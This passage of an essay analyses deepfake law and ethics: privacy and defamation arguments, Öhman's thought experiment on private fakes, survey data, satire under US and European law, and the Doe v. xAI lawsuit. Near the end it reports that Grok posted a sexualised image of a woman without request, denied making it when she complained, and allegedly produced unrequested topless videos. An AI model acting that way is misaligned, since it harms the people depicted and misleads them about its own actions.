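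In an experiment on political deepfakes, a manipulated video could likewise lower a politician's standing even among viewers who realised it was fake. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, researchers recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and showed them either a genuine political address or a manipulated one. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat in Congress, seem to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol.

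These findings cast doubt on the assumption behind *Charleston* that a correction cancels the meaning of a picture. They are weaker evidence about sexual fakes, since none of the experiments used one. Wegner's readers also knew nothing else about Jeanie, whereas a colleague or a voter usually has other reasons for an opinion. Keren-Paz cites the case of Rana Ayyub, who said of the pornographic video that she "could tell it wasn't actually me". Ayyub could tell because she knew her own body, but the strangers who asked for her rates may have believed the video, so her case does not show how a fake affects viewers who know it is fake.

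Keren-Paz's other main example is a poster for a night of fringe rock bands, posted on Facebook in Israel in January 2015. It showed Ayelet Shaked, a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed and wearing an armband that resembled a swastika. No reader could have taken it for a photograph of a real event. Keren-Paz considers the armband a vile but fair attack because it concerned her politics. He objects to the undressing because it used her sex to humiliate her and had nothing to do with her views. Shaked became a minister a few months later, so the poster did not obviously harm her career, but Keren-Paz thinks such pictures deter women from public life.

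It is harder to explain why this violates her privacy. Keren-Paz argues generally that every picture of someone's naked body is private, accurate or not, but he accepts that a labelled fake is more like an opinion or a published fantasy than a report. He answers that a critic who bases an opinion on private facts can still be liable for misusing them, and he counts false versions of those facts as private facts too.

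The privacy argument is weakest when it moves from believable fakes to labelled ones. Someone who sees an unlabelled fake nude thinks he has learned something about the woman's body, while someone who sees a labelled one knows he has not. A stranger has still made her body a topic of public conversation, but harassment describes that more directly than privacy does. Keren-Paz replies that a real nude photograph also serves to harass and humiliate, and courts still treat its publication as a breach of privacy. That is true, but a real photograph also reveals what her body looks like.

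Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, gives up the analogy with privacy. He points out that legislators write anti-deepfake laws in factual terms such as "digital forgeries" and "false" images, although the typical law also covers pictures that would fool no reasonable observer. Because a deepfake only depicts an event, while a photograph records one, a good reason for regulating recordings may not be a good reason for regulating depictions. He thinks these laws really forbid certain outrageous depictions as such, and that they should, because sexual deepfakes cause harm whether or not anyone believes them.

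This creates a legal problem in the United States, where courts are suspicious of any law that bans expression because it is outrageous. The Supreme Court struck down bans on flag burning, which Sobel gives as an example of such laws. He argues that judges have avoided the issue in other cases by treating fictional images as factual records, and that they will find this harder with deepfakes. The answer could affect many state laws, since at least 26 states penalise making or distributing sexual deepfakes without consent, according to a Jotwell review of his article.

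Sobel therefore disagrees with Kugler and Pace about what the survey results can support. If people find a labelled fake as harmful as a real nude photograph, Kugler and Pace see a reason to give both the same constitutional treatment. Sobel holds that equal harm does not make them the same kind of expression. His account seems to fit the bikini reply better, because the woman objects to what the stranger did with her picture in public, not to any fact that viewers learned. But a legislature that adopts his account has to say which depictions are outrageous and defend that choice openly.

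### The "pervert's dilemma"

The private nude raises a different difficulty, because nobody but its maker sees it. Kirkpatrick's argument for a right over one's image starts from a thought experiment by Carl Öhman. Öhman devised it as a puzzle about sexual fantasy, which he called the "pervert's dilemma". It goes as follows:

1. A posts videos of themselves in public, so anyone may watch them.
2. B feeds the videos to a model, which puts A's face on a performer in a pornographic video. B knows that A would disapprove.
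3. The technology guarantees that A can never find out, so A cannot suffer any distress.
4. Nobody can distribute the video, so it cannot affect A's reputation, job or relationships.

Öhman expects most people to say that B has still done something wrong. Yet most people also think it is acceptable for B to fantasize sexually about A, based on the same public videos. In both cases B privately reworks what A chose to show, and A's life is unaffected. Someone who condemns the video but accepts the fantasy has to find a morally relevant difference between them, and steps 3 and 4 rule out the obvious ones.

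Effort does not seem to be the difference, since an elaborate fantasy can take longer than pressing a button without being any worse. Öhman also does not think it matters in itself that the video exists outside B's head if nobody else can ever see it.

Öhman's own answer looks at the practice as a whole. Taken alone, B's video is no worse than a fantasy. But men make most deepfake pornography, women appear in most of it, and together the videos help to reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single video does so. Fantasy is a normal part of life for both sexes and has no comparable social role. Öhman compares the puzzle to judging a racial insult without knowing who belongs to which race, because calling the people "A" and "B" leaves out the facts that make the act objectionable.

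Kirkpatrick accepts that this may explain why such videos are bad for women, but doubts that it explains the wrong to A. He imagines that A is a rich, white, heterosexual Western man, and suspects that most people would still think B had wronged him. Öhman's answer also makes it hard to say what B in particular has done wrong if one more video makes no difference to the position of women.

The philosopher John Danaher makes a more damaging objection in *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He argues that whether deepfakes oppress women depends largely on how people share them and use them as weapons. Öhman's thought experiment rules out sharing, so his answer relies on consequences he has already excluded. Danaher adds that Öhman's argument repeats an old feminist criticism of all pornography and is open to the same disputes, including whether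 pornography's social meaning can change. The argument could also apply to a man who draws sexual pictures of women he has met. Öhman thinks such drawings differ from deepfakes because men do not commonly use them to oppress women, but critics of pornography might say that the same attitudes produce both.

On Kirkpatrick's Authority Interest View, when B makes a fake of A, B makes a decision about A's image that was A's to make, whereas a fantasy stays in B's mind.

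### Doubts about the intuition

All of these answers assume that B does something wrong. Danaher is not sure. He knows of no deepfake that nobody could ever share, and he thinks he might find the video less objectionable if the main harms disappeared. Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will not share the intuition that private fakes are wrong. He contrasts these fakes with the rape of an unconscious woman, which almost everyone considers a grave wrong even if she never learns of it. He also cites the philosophers Story and Jenkins, who find it "not obvious" that making deepfake pornography and keeping it to oneself is inherently wrong.

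Kirkpatrick also describes a version in which software picks photographs at random and turns them into pornography, and the user never learns who is in them. He uses it to argue that B need not think of A as a sexual object, or think of A at all. On the Authority Interest View, the user still acts wrongly. Many readers may feel less certain about this version than about the original, which suggests that they objected partly to B's attitude and not only to the unauthorised use of a face.

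Keren-Paz goes further and opposes any liability for making an intimate fake purely for one's own use. He treats the image as a fantasy in physical form and thinks regulating fantasies is oppressive. Upskirting and hacking cross a physical boundary around the victim, but it is far from clear that making a fake does. In his view, the wrong begins when someone communicates the fantasy to another person or to its subject. A man who tells a colleague that he has made such a picture of her may therefore be liable to her even if he never shows it to anybody.

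He adds a strict condition that if the image gets out, its maker should be liable for the harm, even if the leak was an accident or somebody else's doing, like a landowner whose reservoir floods a neighbour. This is a sensible response to Danaher's point about technology. Phones get stolen, people lose control of their accounts, and the operators of nudification apps receive the photographs users upload. A real private nude never meets Öhman's conditions, even if it stays private.

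But a duty to pay after a leak does not help much if the maker has no money or the victim cannot identify him. A legislature could reasonably ban making the image because it might leak, without deciding whether Öhman's B does anything wrong. Risk alone would also count against a diary in which someone describes a fantasy about a colleague, though, since diaries leak too. Legislators would have to distinguish the image from the diary by degree, because a realistic picture spreads faster and humiliates more.

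### How 315 people judged fakes of themselves

Öhman had no data on what most people think about such videos. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, came close to testing his claim. They recruited 335 American adults through Prolific, an online survey service, and analysed 315 responses after excluding 20 people who failed an attention check or gave incoherent answers. The survey asked respondents to imagine that someone had used generative AI to make a video of them and that they did not know the video existed.

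The researchers based the design on contextual integrity. They varied who made the video (an intimate partner or a stranger), what it showed the respondent doing (performing a sexual act, saying something or playing a sport) and why it was made (for entertainment, for sexual pleasure or to harm the respondent). This gave 18 scenarios, and each respondent saw three at random. For each one, they rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was to make the video, share it in private or in public, reshare it, and search for it online.

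In the median scenario, 90% of respondents said it was unacceptable to make the video, and about 94% said the same of each kind of sharing. Only 53% objected to searching for it. People may blame those who create and spread a fake more than those who look for it.

Of the sexual scenarios, respondents judged a video made by a partner for sexual pleasure least harshly, but 82% still considered it unacceptable. When a partner made a video of them for entertainment, 45% objected if it showed them saying something and 32% if it showed them playing a sport. About 52 people rated each scenario, so chance could shift any of these three figures by ten points or more.

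The table shows how each detail changed the odds that a respondent would choose a more lenient rating. A figure of 13.4 means the odds were 13.4 times as high, and a figure near 1 means the detail made little difference.

| Change in the scenario | Making the video | Sharing it privately | Sharing it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner instead of a stranger | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
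| Playing a sport instead of a sexual act | 13.4 | 34.7 | 66.6 |
| Saying something instead of a sexual act | 5.4 | 11.0 | 19.5 |
| For entertainment instead of to cause harm | 18.9 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| For sexual pleasure instead of to cause harm | 7.4 | 1.4 (could be chance) | 1.2 (could be chance) |

Respondents treated sexual pleasure as a partial excuse for making a video but not for sharing one. This distinction between a private fantasy and its publication gives some support to Keren-Paz. One respondent wrote, "As long as it doesn't get shared I think it's ok." Another disliked the idea but compared it to writing down a fantasy or drawing a picture. However, most respondents did not treat making and sharing so differently, and their most common objection to making a video was the lack of consent.

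The participants did not object to sexual images in general. Of the 154 who had judged a sexual fake made by a partner and answered the question, 116 thought it totally acceptable for a couple to make real intimate pictures by agreement, but none thought it totally acceptable for one partner to make a fake without the other's knowledge.

Purpose also mattered when the video was innocent. The odds of a lenient rating were about 49 times higher for a sports video than for a sexual one if the maker meant to cause harm, but only about four times higher if he made it for sexual pleasure. "It just grosses me out, even if it's just sports," one person wrote. A law that lists body parts would not address this complaint, and neither would an image filter that checks only for nudity.

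Respondents were more lenient toward a partner who made a video for entertainment or pleasure than toward a stranger, but not toward a partner who meant to cause harm. Men were more lenient than other respondents, and their odds of being lenient about making a video were about 2.5 times as high. The sports video made by a partner is the scenario most like the friend's edit. About two thirds of respondents did not object to it, although nobody had asked their permission. That counts against a general rule requiring consent, but the third who did object are too many to dismiss.

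### Other surveys

The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* describes a representative 2025 survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales. About a quarter accepted, or felt neutral about, making, viewing, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes without consent.

That looks more tolerant than the American results, but the questions differed. Brigham and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves in the video, and people probably object more strongly to a fake of themselves than to one of a stranger. The British figure also combines legal with moral acceptability, and approval with indifference. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries that predates the vignette study, found that respondents considered deepfake pornography harmful, though few knew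 much about it.

Wording matters just as much in surveys about likeness in general. Government Technology reports that 84% of Americans in a Boston University survey agreed that the law should protect people from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. Taken literally, such a law would cover the partner's sports video, which most of Brigham's respondents would tolerate. People seem to endorse a broad right in the abstract but make exceptions in particular cases.

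PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, from May 2026, describes a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Only 3.2% admitted that they had made, shared or threatened to share a fake sexual image of another adult without permission, but 18% had viewed one. The vignette study found a similar gap between making a fake and searching for one. The 3.2% figure is probably too low, since some people will not admit to abuse in a questionnaire.

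### From attitudes to right and wrong

Such surveys are good evidence about norms, which an analyst needs at the first stage of contextual integrity. They suggest that Americans have a strong norm against making sexual fakes without consent, and a much weaker one against harmless edits by people they know. But men and women answer differently, and averaging their answers would give the group that is less often targeted an equal say in how much protection the other deserves.

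A majority can also be mistaken. Most Americans once disapproved of marriages between Black and white people, but that did not make such marriages wrong. The respondents who called the videos "creepy", "weird" or "nasty" may have noticed a real wrong or only felt disgust. Their reasons are more useful than their ratings, because a reader can assess an argument about consent but not a feeling of disgust.

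The vignette study also did not meet Öhman's conditions. In the scenario, respondents were unaware of the video, but nothing stopped them from finding out later or stopped the maker from sharing it, so some may have rated that risk. Researchers could test this by telling one group that the file deletes itself unseen, and by asking other groups about a realistic drawing, a written story and a fantasy. If Danaher's doubts are justified, the guarantee of deletion should make ratings much milder, whereas it should make little difference if Kirkpatrick has identified the wrong correctly.

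Varying the person depicted would test Öhman's own answer, and some evidence already exists. According to PsyPost's *New research links deepfake to psychopathic tendencies*, the forensic psychologist Dean Fido and his colleagues showed each of 290 people in Britain one of four stories about a sexual deepfake, varying the victim's sex and fame. In Brigham and colleagues' summary, people took fakes of celebrities less seriously, especially male celebrities, and thought making a fake for private gratification was less harmful than sharing it. Öhman would expect the leniency towards fakes of famous men. But people may also be lenient because they pity the famous less. And a fake can be less serious and still wrong the person depicted, so Kirkpatrick's rich man may have a complaint too.

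The accounts of women who have discovered fakes of themselves are the best evidence of what discovery does to someone, but they cannot help with Öhman's case. A woman who knows about the fake is no longer in the position of A, who does not know, and she may be upset partly because she has found out.

### Where existing laws stand

Laws differ on whether labelling a fake avoids liability. In English defamation law since *Charleston*, a clear explanation can defeat the claim, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers fakes of adults only if they look authentic. The DEFIANCE and NO FAKES bills would let a victim win despite a label. Laws also differ on fakes that are never shared. English and South Korean criminal law punishes the maker of a sexual fake even if nobody else sees it, and China's Civil Code forbids producing anyone's portrait without consent. Germany's image-rights statute, Australia's Online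 Safety Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act do not cover an image that its maker keeps to himself, which is the result that Keren-Paz recommends.

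## Satire, politics and art

A law that bans fakes regardless of how they are labeled or whether anyone believes them also bans some satire. In the summer of 2026, a political ad showed California's governor, Gavin Newsom, operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks his successor, according to The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). Probably no voter mistook the ad for real footage. Other campaign material is harder to classify. Shamy (2026), in *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics*, describes attack ads that blur satire and deception, and calls Texas a testing ground for the limits of election law and free speech.

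### Strict scrutiny and *Hustler v. Falwell*

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. When a law singles out speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A few long-established categories of speech, including defamation, fraud and obscenity, receive much less protection, but falsehood in general is not one of them. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, partly because other people could expose the lie.

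A legislature that wants to ban some deepfakes must therefore fit the ban into an established category of unprotected speech or write it narrowly enough to survive strict scrutiny. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), for example, Minnesota's highest court applied strict scrutiny to a ban on sharing real intimate images without consent and upheld it.

*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) limits when public figures can recover damages for parody. Hustler, a pornographic magazine, had printed a mock advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell describes losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. Small print told readers not to take it seriously. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the page as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award. It held that public figures cannot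 recover for the distress a publication causes unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher made with actual malice. Chief Justice Rehnquist thought that a test of "outrageousness" would let jurors punish speakers for views they disliked.

*Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), which protected an outrageous parody of a public figure, is the obstacle to Sobel's proposal that legislators openly ban sexual deepfakes as outrageous depictions. The obstacle is much smaller when the target is a private person. The Court extended similar protection to speech about private people in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), but only because the speech concerned public issues. A stranger who replies to a woman's post by having a chatbot undress her says nothing about any public issue, so a legislature has more room to protect her than to protect a public figure like Falwell.

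### California's election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political videos as Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement that used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. Elon Musk reposted it on X, and California governor Gavin Newsom responded that such manipulation should be illegal. Newsom signed two laws on the subject in September.

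One of them, AB 2839, covered deceptive digital content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. It applied to people who distributed such content knowing it was false, or recklessly disregarding whether it was, if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a label, but its text had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, and Kohls complained that it would fill his screen. The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content.

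Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed AB 2839. Two weeks later, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and blocked all of it except a disclosure rule for audio recordings. Defamation law compensates people for harm to their reputations, but AB 2839 also covered material that might only cost a candidate votes, as most political satire is meant to do. Mendez thought candidates could respond to a fake with their own speech or sue under existing law. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with section 230, and then AB 2839 because it violated the First Amendment.

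On his view of labels, the campaigner in the satire test case helps herself by captioning her clip, because the caption shows that she is not asserting a fact. But when the state dictates the caption and its size, it is compelling speech, and a caption that covers the picture destroys the joke.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota has kept its 2023 law, which makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) sets out the penalties, which run to five years in prison in aggravated cases. A candidate for state or local office who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or the office.

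Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. Someone who has not yet faced prosecution can challenge a criminal law only if it arguably covers what he does. Minnesota's ban covers a fake only if it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Judge Laura Provinzino, citing the line of cases that began with *Falwell*, concluded that this wording excludes all true parody. Because Kohls had labeled his videos as parody and disclosed the digital editing, the ban did not cover them and he had no standing to challenge it.

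Franson had shared two items. One showed Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his forearms flew off, and Judge Provinzino was confident nobody would believe it. The other was the Harris video, which Franson reposted from Musk's account without Kohls's label. Minnesota's lawyers argued that even the unlabelled video was too implausible to fall under the state's law. Provinzino disagreed, noting that Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had treated Musk's post as realistic, and found that Franson had standing. But Franson had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction and had voted for the original bill, so Provinzino refused to suspend the law.

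The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld that refusal on 9 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Steven Colloton relied on the delay, which undercut Franson's claim of urgency. The state can enforce the ban while the lawsuit continues. Neither court decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment, so the ruling does not contradict *Kohls v. Bonta*. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that in a separate case brought by X, Provinzino dismissed the company's section 230 argument because it had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent the law requires. She left its free-speech claim for later.

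Provinzino's reading is reassuring for satirists who label their work, though other judges need not follow it. It is less reassuring for people who share the clip. A supporter who reposts a lawful joke after its caption has disappeared can face prosecution if she knows the clip is fake and wants it to affect the vote.

The statute also exempts performances that depend on a human impersonator's skill. A comedian who delivers Kohls's script in a perfect imitation of Harris commits no crime, however many listeners she fools. Kirkpatrick draws a similar line between depicting a person and simulating her. That line is no easier to defend here, because voters who believe the impression are just as misinformed as those who believe a deepfake.

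### Transformative use

Publicity law has had to accommodate art and commentary for longer than the deepfake statutes have. The best-known defence comes from *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). The artist Gary Saderup had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a film comedy trio, without permission from the company that owned their publicity rights. California's Supreme Court borrowed an idea from copyright law and asked whether he had transformed the likeness. An artist may use a celebrity's face as raw material for something new, but not if the likeness is "the very sum and substance" of the work. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilful, was literal. The court thought Andy Warhol's portraits of film stars might pass, because Warhol used them to comment on celebrity.

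Later decisions show how the test works. In 2003 the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains. In 2011 a California appeals court ruled against the makers of a video game in which realistic avatars of the band No Doubt performed songs, as the band itself did.

On this reasoning the politician in the labelled satire has an argument, because his face and voice are copied exactly and he is shown doing what politicians do, defending a policy. But the campaigner would probably win. The words are hers, and the humour comes from the gap between the praise and the policy's record. The judges in Saderup's case expressly counted "heavy-handed lampooning" and "subtle social criticism" as ways of transforming a likeness. They also asked whether a work's value came mainly from the celebrity's fame, and the campaigner is not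 selling anything.

In California she might not need the test. Section 3344, the state's publicity statute, does not require consent for uses in connection with news, public affairs or a political campaign. The Ninth Circuit went further in *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), a suit by a soldier who believed that *The Hurt Locker* portrayed him. The court held that applying California's publicity law to the film would be a content-based restriction on speech that could not survive strict scrutiny.

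These protections don't help the advertiser in the fake endorsement, who uses the likeness to sell an investment. Sexual fakes are harder to decide. The test measures how much the defendant added, and a man who turns a photograph of a woman into a nude has added an entire body. He could cite the half-worm comic in his defense. A judge could answer that the nude makes no comment, but that would be a judgment about the value of the addition rather than its extent. It is also unclear whose creativity counts when a user types a short prompt and a model generates the rest. In the Reface case, the judge was not persuaded, at least at that early stage, that changing only the face was enough.

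### The dispute over the NO FAKES Act

Judges apply the transformative use test after someone has sued. The NO FAKES bill instead lists satire and parody among its exclusions. Platforms would be the first to decide whether an exclusion applies when they receive a removal notice.

On 30 September 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but lets a single senator block a bill, and Ted Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays a Politico report, he explained his objection by asking whether the AI images that President Trump regularly shares, or articles in the satirical newspaper The Onion, might break the law. He offered to work with Blackburn on the text. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed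 at scams that would be illegal offline. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz objected again on 17 November.

His examples are less worrying than the removal of lawful satire before any case reaches court. If The Onion were sued, a court would very probably apply the exclusion for satire, and much of what the paper publishes contains no realistic replica of anyone. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful commentary easier to suppress. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, has also criticised the bill. NetChoice, a technology industry group, sees "a dangerous financial incentive" for platforms to remove too much, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes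 bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). A platform that ignores a valid notice risks heavy damages, but it has no comparable incentive to keep a lawful joke online.

Unlike NetChoice, TikTok and YouTube support the bill. Its sponsors answer the free-speech objection by pointing to the counter-notice and the penalty for knowingly false notices.

That answer is adequate for a comedy sketch or a song, which loses little by being offline for two weeks, but it works poorly for an election. If the politician in the labelled satire sends a notice ten days before the vote, the platform removes the clip. Even if the campaigner finds a notary and files her counter-notice the next day, the platform must wait at least 14 days to restore it, and by then the election is over. A well-funded campaign might think the penalty for a false notice worth paying. A much shorter wait for clips about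 candidates would remove most of this problem without weakening protection for the woman in the bikini reply.

Some political fakes are not satire. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, spoke words that the real Schumer had said to a reporter, but not on camera. A defamation claim would be difficult because the quotation was genuine. On Kirkpatrick's view, Schumer still has a complaint, like the victim of the forged cheque. Under the NO FAKES bill, the committee would struggle to defend the video as parody and would have to persuade a court that the video was commentary or criticism.

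### How European courts balance privacy and expression

European judges do not begin with a presumption against laws that restrict speech because of its content. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8, which covers a person's image, and expression in Article 10. Neither has automatic priority. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), a case about holiday photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco, the European Court of Human Rights listed what national courts should weigh:

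- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest;
- how well known the person is, and what the publication is about;
- how the person has behaved towards the press before;
- the content, form and consequences of the publication;
- the circumstances in which the photographer took the pictures.

Every relevant factor favours the campaigner with the labelled satire, because she is mocking a serving politician over a public policy and deceives nobody. The same factors weigh against the bikini reply, because its target is not well known and the picture is degrading and contributes to no debate. No single American rule separates the two cases as clearly.

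*Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) concerned a painting close to a sexual fake. Otto Mühl had shown a crowd of public figures in sexual positions, with painted naked bodies and heads cut from newspaper photographs. One of them, the Austrian politician Walter Meischberger, obtained an order against exhibiting the picture. The European Court of Human Rights found, by four votes to three, that the order violated the artists' association's freedom of expression. It described satire as art that works by "exaggeration and distortion of reality", and reasoned that the painting obviously did not show real events. That argument would be weaker for a photorealistic version made with an image model, even a labelled one, because only the label would mark it as a distortion.

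National courts working within the same convention can be stricter. In 1987 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to protect cartoons that showed Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, as a copulating pig. It held that they attacked his human dignity, which artistic freedom cannot override. The US Supreme Court, which decided *Falwell* the following year, would surely have protected the cartoons. The German court added in its Ron Sommer decision that satire does not excuse a hidden alteration that viewers take for fact.

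Balancing is also slow. The judgment on Mühl's painting came in 2007, nine years after the 1998 exhibition. A small publisher who receives a complaint needs to know at once whether to take a picture down, and because the five factors have no fixed weights, she will often choose to be cautious. EU data protection law also relies on balancing. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with journalism, art and literature, and they have done so in different ways.

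### Defences for a naked president

The labelled satire is an easy case for most of these rules because it is not sexual. In July 2025 the American cartoon series *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic fake video of President Trump stripping naked in a desert. The video was political, explicit and obviously fake, and nobody had asked for his consent.

The producers would not be liable for defamation under American law, because no viewer took the scene as fact. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would probably not apply either, because the scene was about a matter of public concern and did not look authentic. The NO FAKES bill's exclusion for satire would cover the producers only if comic nudity is not a "lascivious" display. English law on intimate images has no exception for satire, so a defendant would have to plead reasonable excuse, and a court might not accept mocking a president as one.

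| Framework | Main protection for satire | How far courts have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Parody states no fact; truth; opinion; actual malice for public figures | Many decades of judgments |
| US right of publicity | Transformative use; exceptions for news and politics | Regularly since 2001, with uneven results |
| European image rights | Balancing of Articles 8 and 10; statutory exceptions for art and contemporary history | Often, but outcomes are hard to predict |
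| Sexual abuse laws | Public concern in the US; reasonable excuse in England | Hardly at all for political fakes |
| Contextual integrity | None written down | Never, because it is a theory and not a law |

An analyst using contextual integrity could still defend the campaigner. People expect voters to mock office-holders, and mockery helps them hold politicians to account, which is one purpose of political life. But satirists often succeed by deliberately breaking the norms of a setting. Suppose a minister shares a beach photograph with friends during a flood, one of them leaks it, and a satirist uses an AI model to put the flooded town behind his sunbed. She has taken the picture out of its original setting and altered it without consent, which is a prima facie breach. Her defence would then depend on whether an evaluator gave more weight to democracy than to the minister's privacy. A defamation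 lawyer could tell her before she published that, with an obvious montage, she would not be making a false claim about where he was.

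## When the maker of the tool is liable

Women who find sexual fakes of themselves often don't know whom to sue. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites testimony that more than half of victims cannot identify the person responsible. Even an identified harasser may have no money, and a judgment against him does not stop the next user. Victims have therefore begun to sue the company whose software made the picture.

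xAI also does more to make and publish an altered image than toolmakers used to. Tracey Bantz altered Deputy Kiesau's photograph himself, and she sued him, not the maker of his editing software. When a Grok user types a sentence, xAI's model makes the picture and Grok's account posts it. xAI still holds its users responsible. In July 2026 it filed its first suit against a user, a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

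### Section 230 and a model's own output

Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from most liability for their users' posts, is the first obstacle for an American victim who sues the company. Its main rule is that the provider of an online service does not count as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so it does not protect a company from liability for content the company helps to create.

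No appeals court has settled whether a generated image is the company's own content. The argument that it is starts from what the model contributes. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit refused immunity to a website that had contributed materially to what made its users' posts unlawful, by requiring them to answer discriminatory questions. In the bikini reply, the stranger supplies a photograph and a few words, and xAI's model draws the body, which is the objectionable part. During the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI output that goes beyond choosing or arranging other people's content would not be protected.

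xAI can answer from the same Ninth Circuit decision, which kept immunity for "neutral tools" that users turn to unlawful ends. An editor that obeys any instruction looks neutral, since the user is the one who asks for a bikini. The answer is weaker when the model goes further than the request. In Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the law firm alleges that Grok gave a reporter topless videos of Taylor Swift that the reporter had not asked for.

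A second way around section 230 is to bring a claim that does not treat the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because the parents' claim concerned the design of Snap's product, not anything a user had posted.

### *Doe v. xAI*

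The leading American case closely resembles the bikini reply. On 2 January 2026 a woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted a version of her in a revealing bikini. She reported it several times a day, and X removed it on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. When she complained to Grok, the chatbot denied making the picture. She lost about five hours' pay.

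On 23 January Berger Montague sued xAI in federal court in San José on behalf of her and everyone in the United States whom Grok had shown in a sexualised or revealing deepfake without consent. The firm brought eleven claims, which draw on nearly every legal idea discussed so far:

| Legal idea | Claims | Hardest point to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A defective or careless product | Design defect; manufacturing defect, as an alternative; negligence | That software is a product and that her distress is the right kind of injury |
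| Likeness | Appropriation under judge-made law; section 3344 of California's Civil Code | That xAI used her picture to sell Grok |
| Privacy | Intrusion into private affairs; the privacy right in California's constitution | That altering a public photograph invades a private sphere |
| Defamation | Defamation | That viewers took the picture for a real photograph |
| Other wrongs | Public nuisance; intentional infliction of emotional distress; unfair competition | That xAI's conduct was outrageous, unfair or harmful to the public at large |

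The likeness claims depend on Berger Montague's ingenious argument that Grok's two weeks of open access were a free trial. Any X user could have Grok make pictures from 24 December until 8 January, when xAI restricted the feature to subscribers. Treating that period as a trial would make the woman's picture a sample that advertised the subscription. This argument is harder to make than Kyland Young's against the face-swap app.

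The privacy claims come close to contextual integrity. Under California law, an invasion of privacy has to be an "egregious breach of social norms", and the woman's lawyers point to the public outcry as evidence of what people could reasonably expect. A court that accepted this would be enforcing norms much like those Nissenbaum describes, though under tort and constitutional law rather than her theory.

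On the defamation claim, the woman's lawyers stress that the picture carried no mark showing it was fake. She panicked partly because people might think she had taken it herself. xAI can reply that the user's request was visible in the thread. None of the eleven claims relies on a sexual abuse law, and the federal definition of an intimate image would not cover a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini anyway.

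The lawsuit had four plaintiffs by the summer, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. One is a man who had posted a shirtless photograph. Another is a woman whose father allegedly used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. She is not alleged to use X. On 30 July Judge Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

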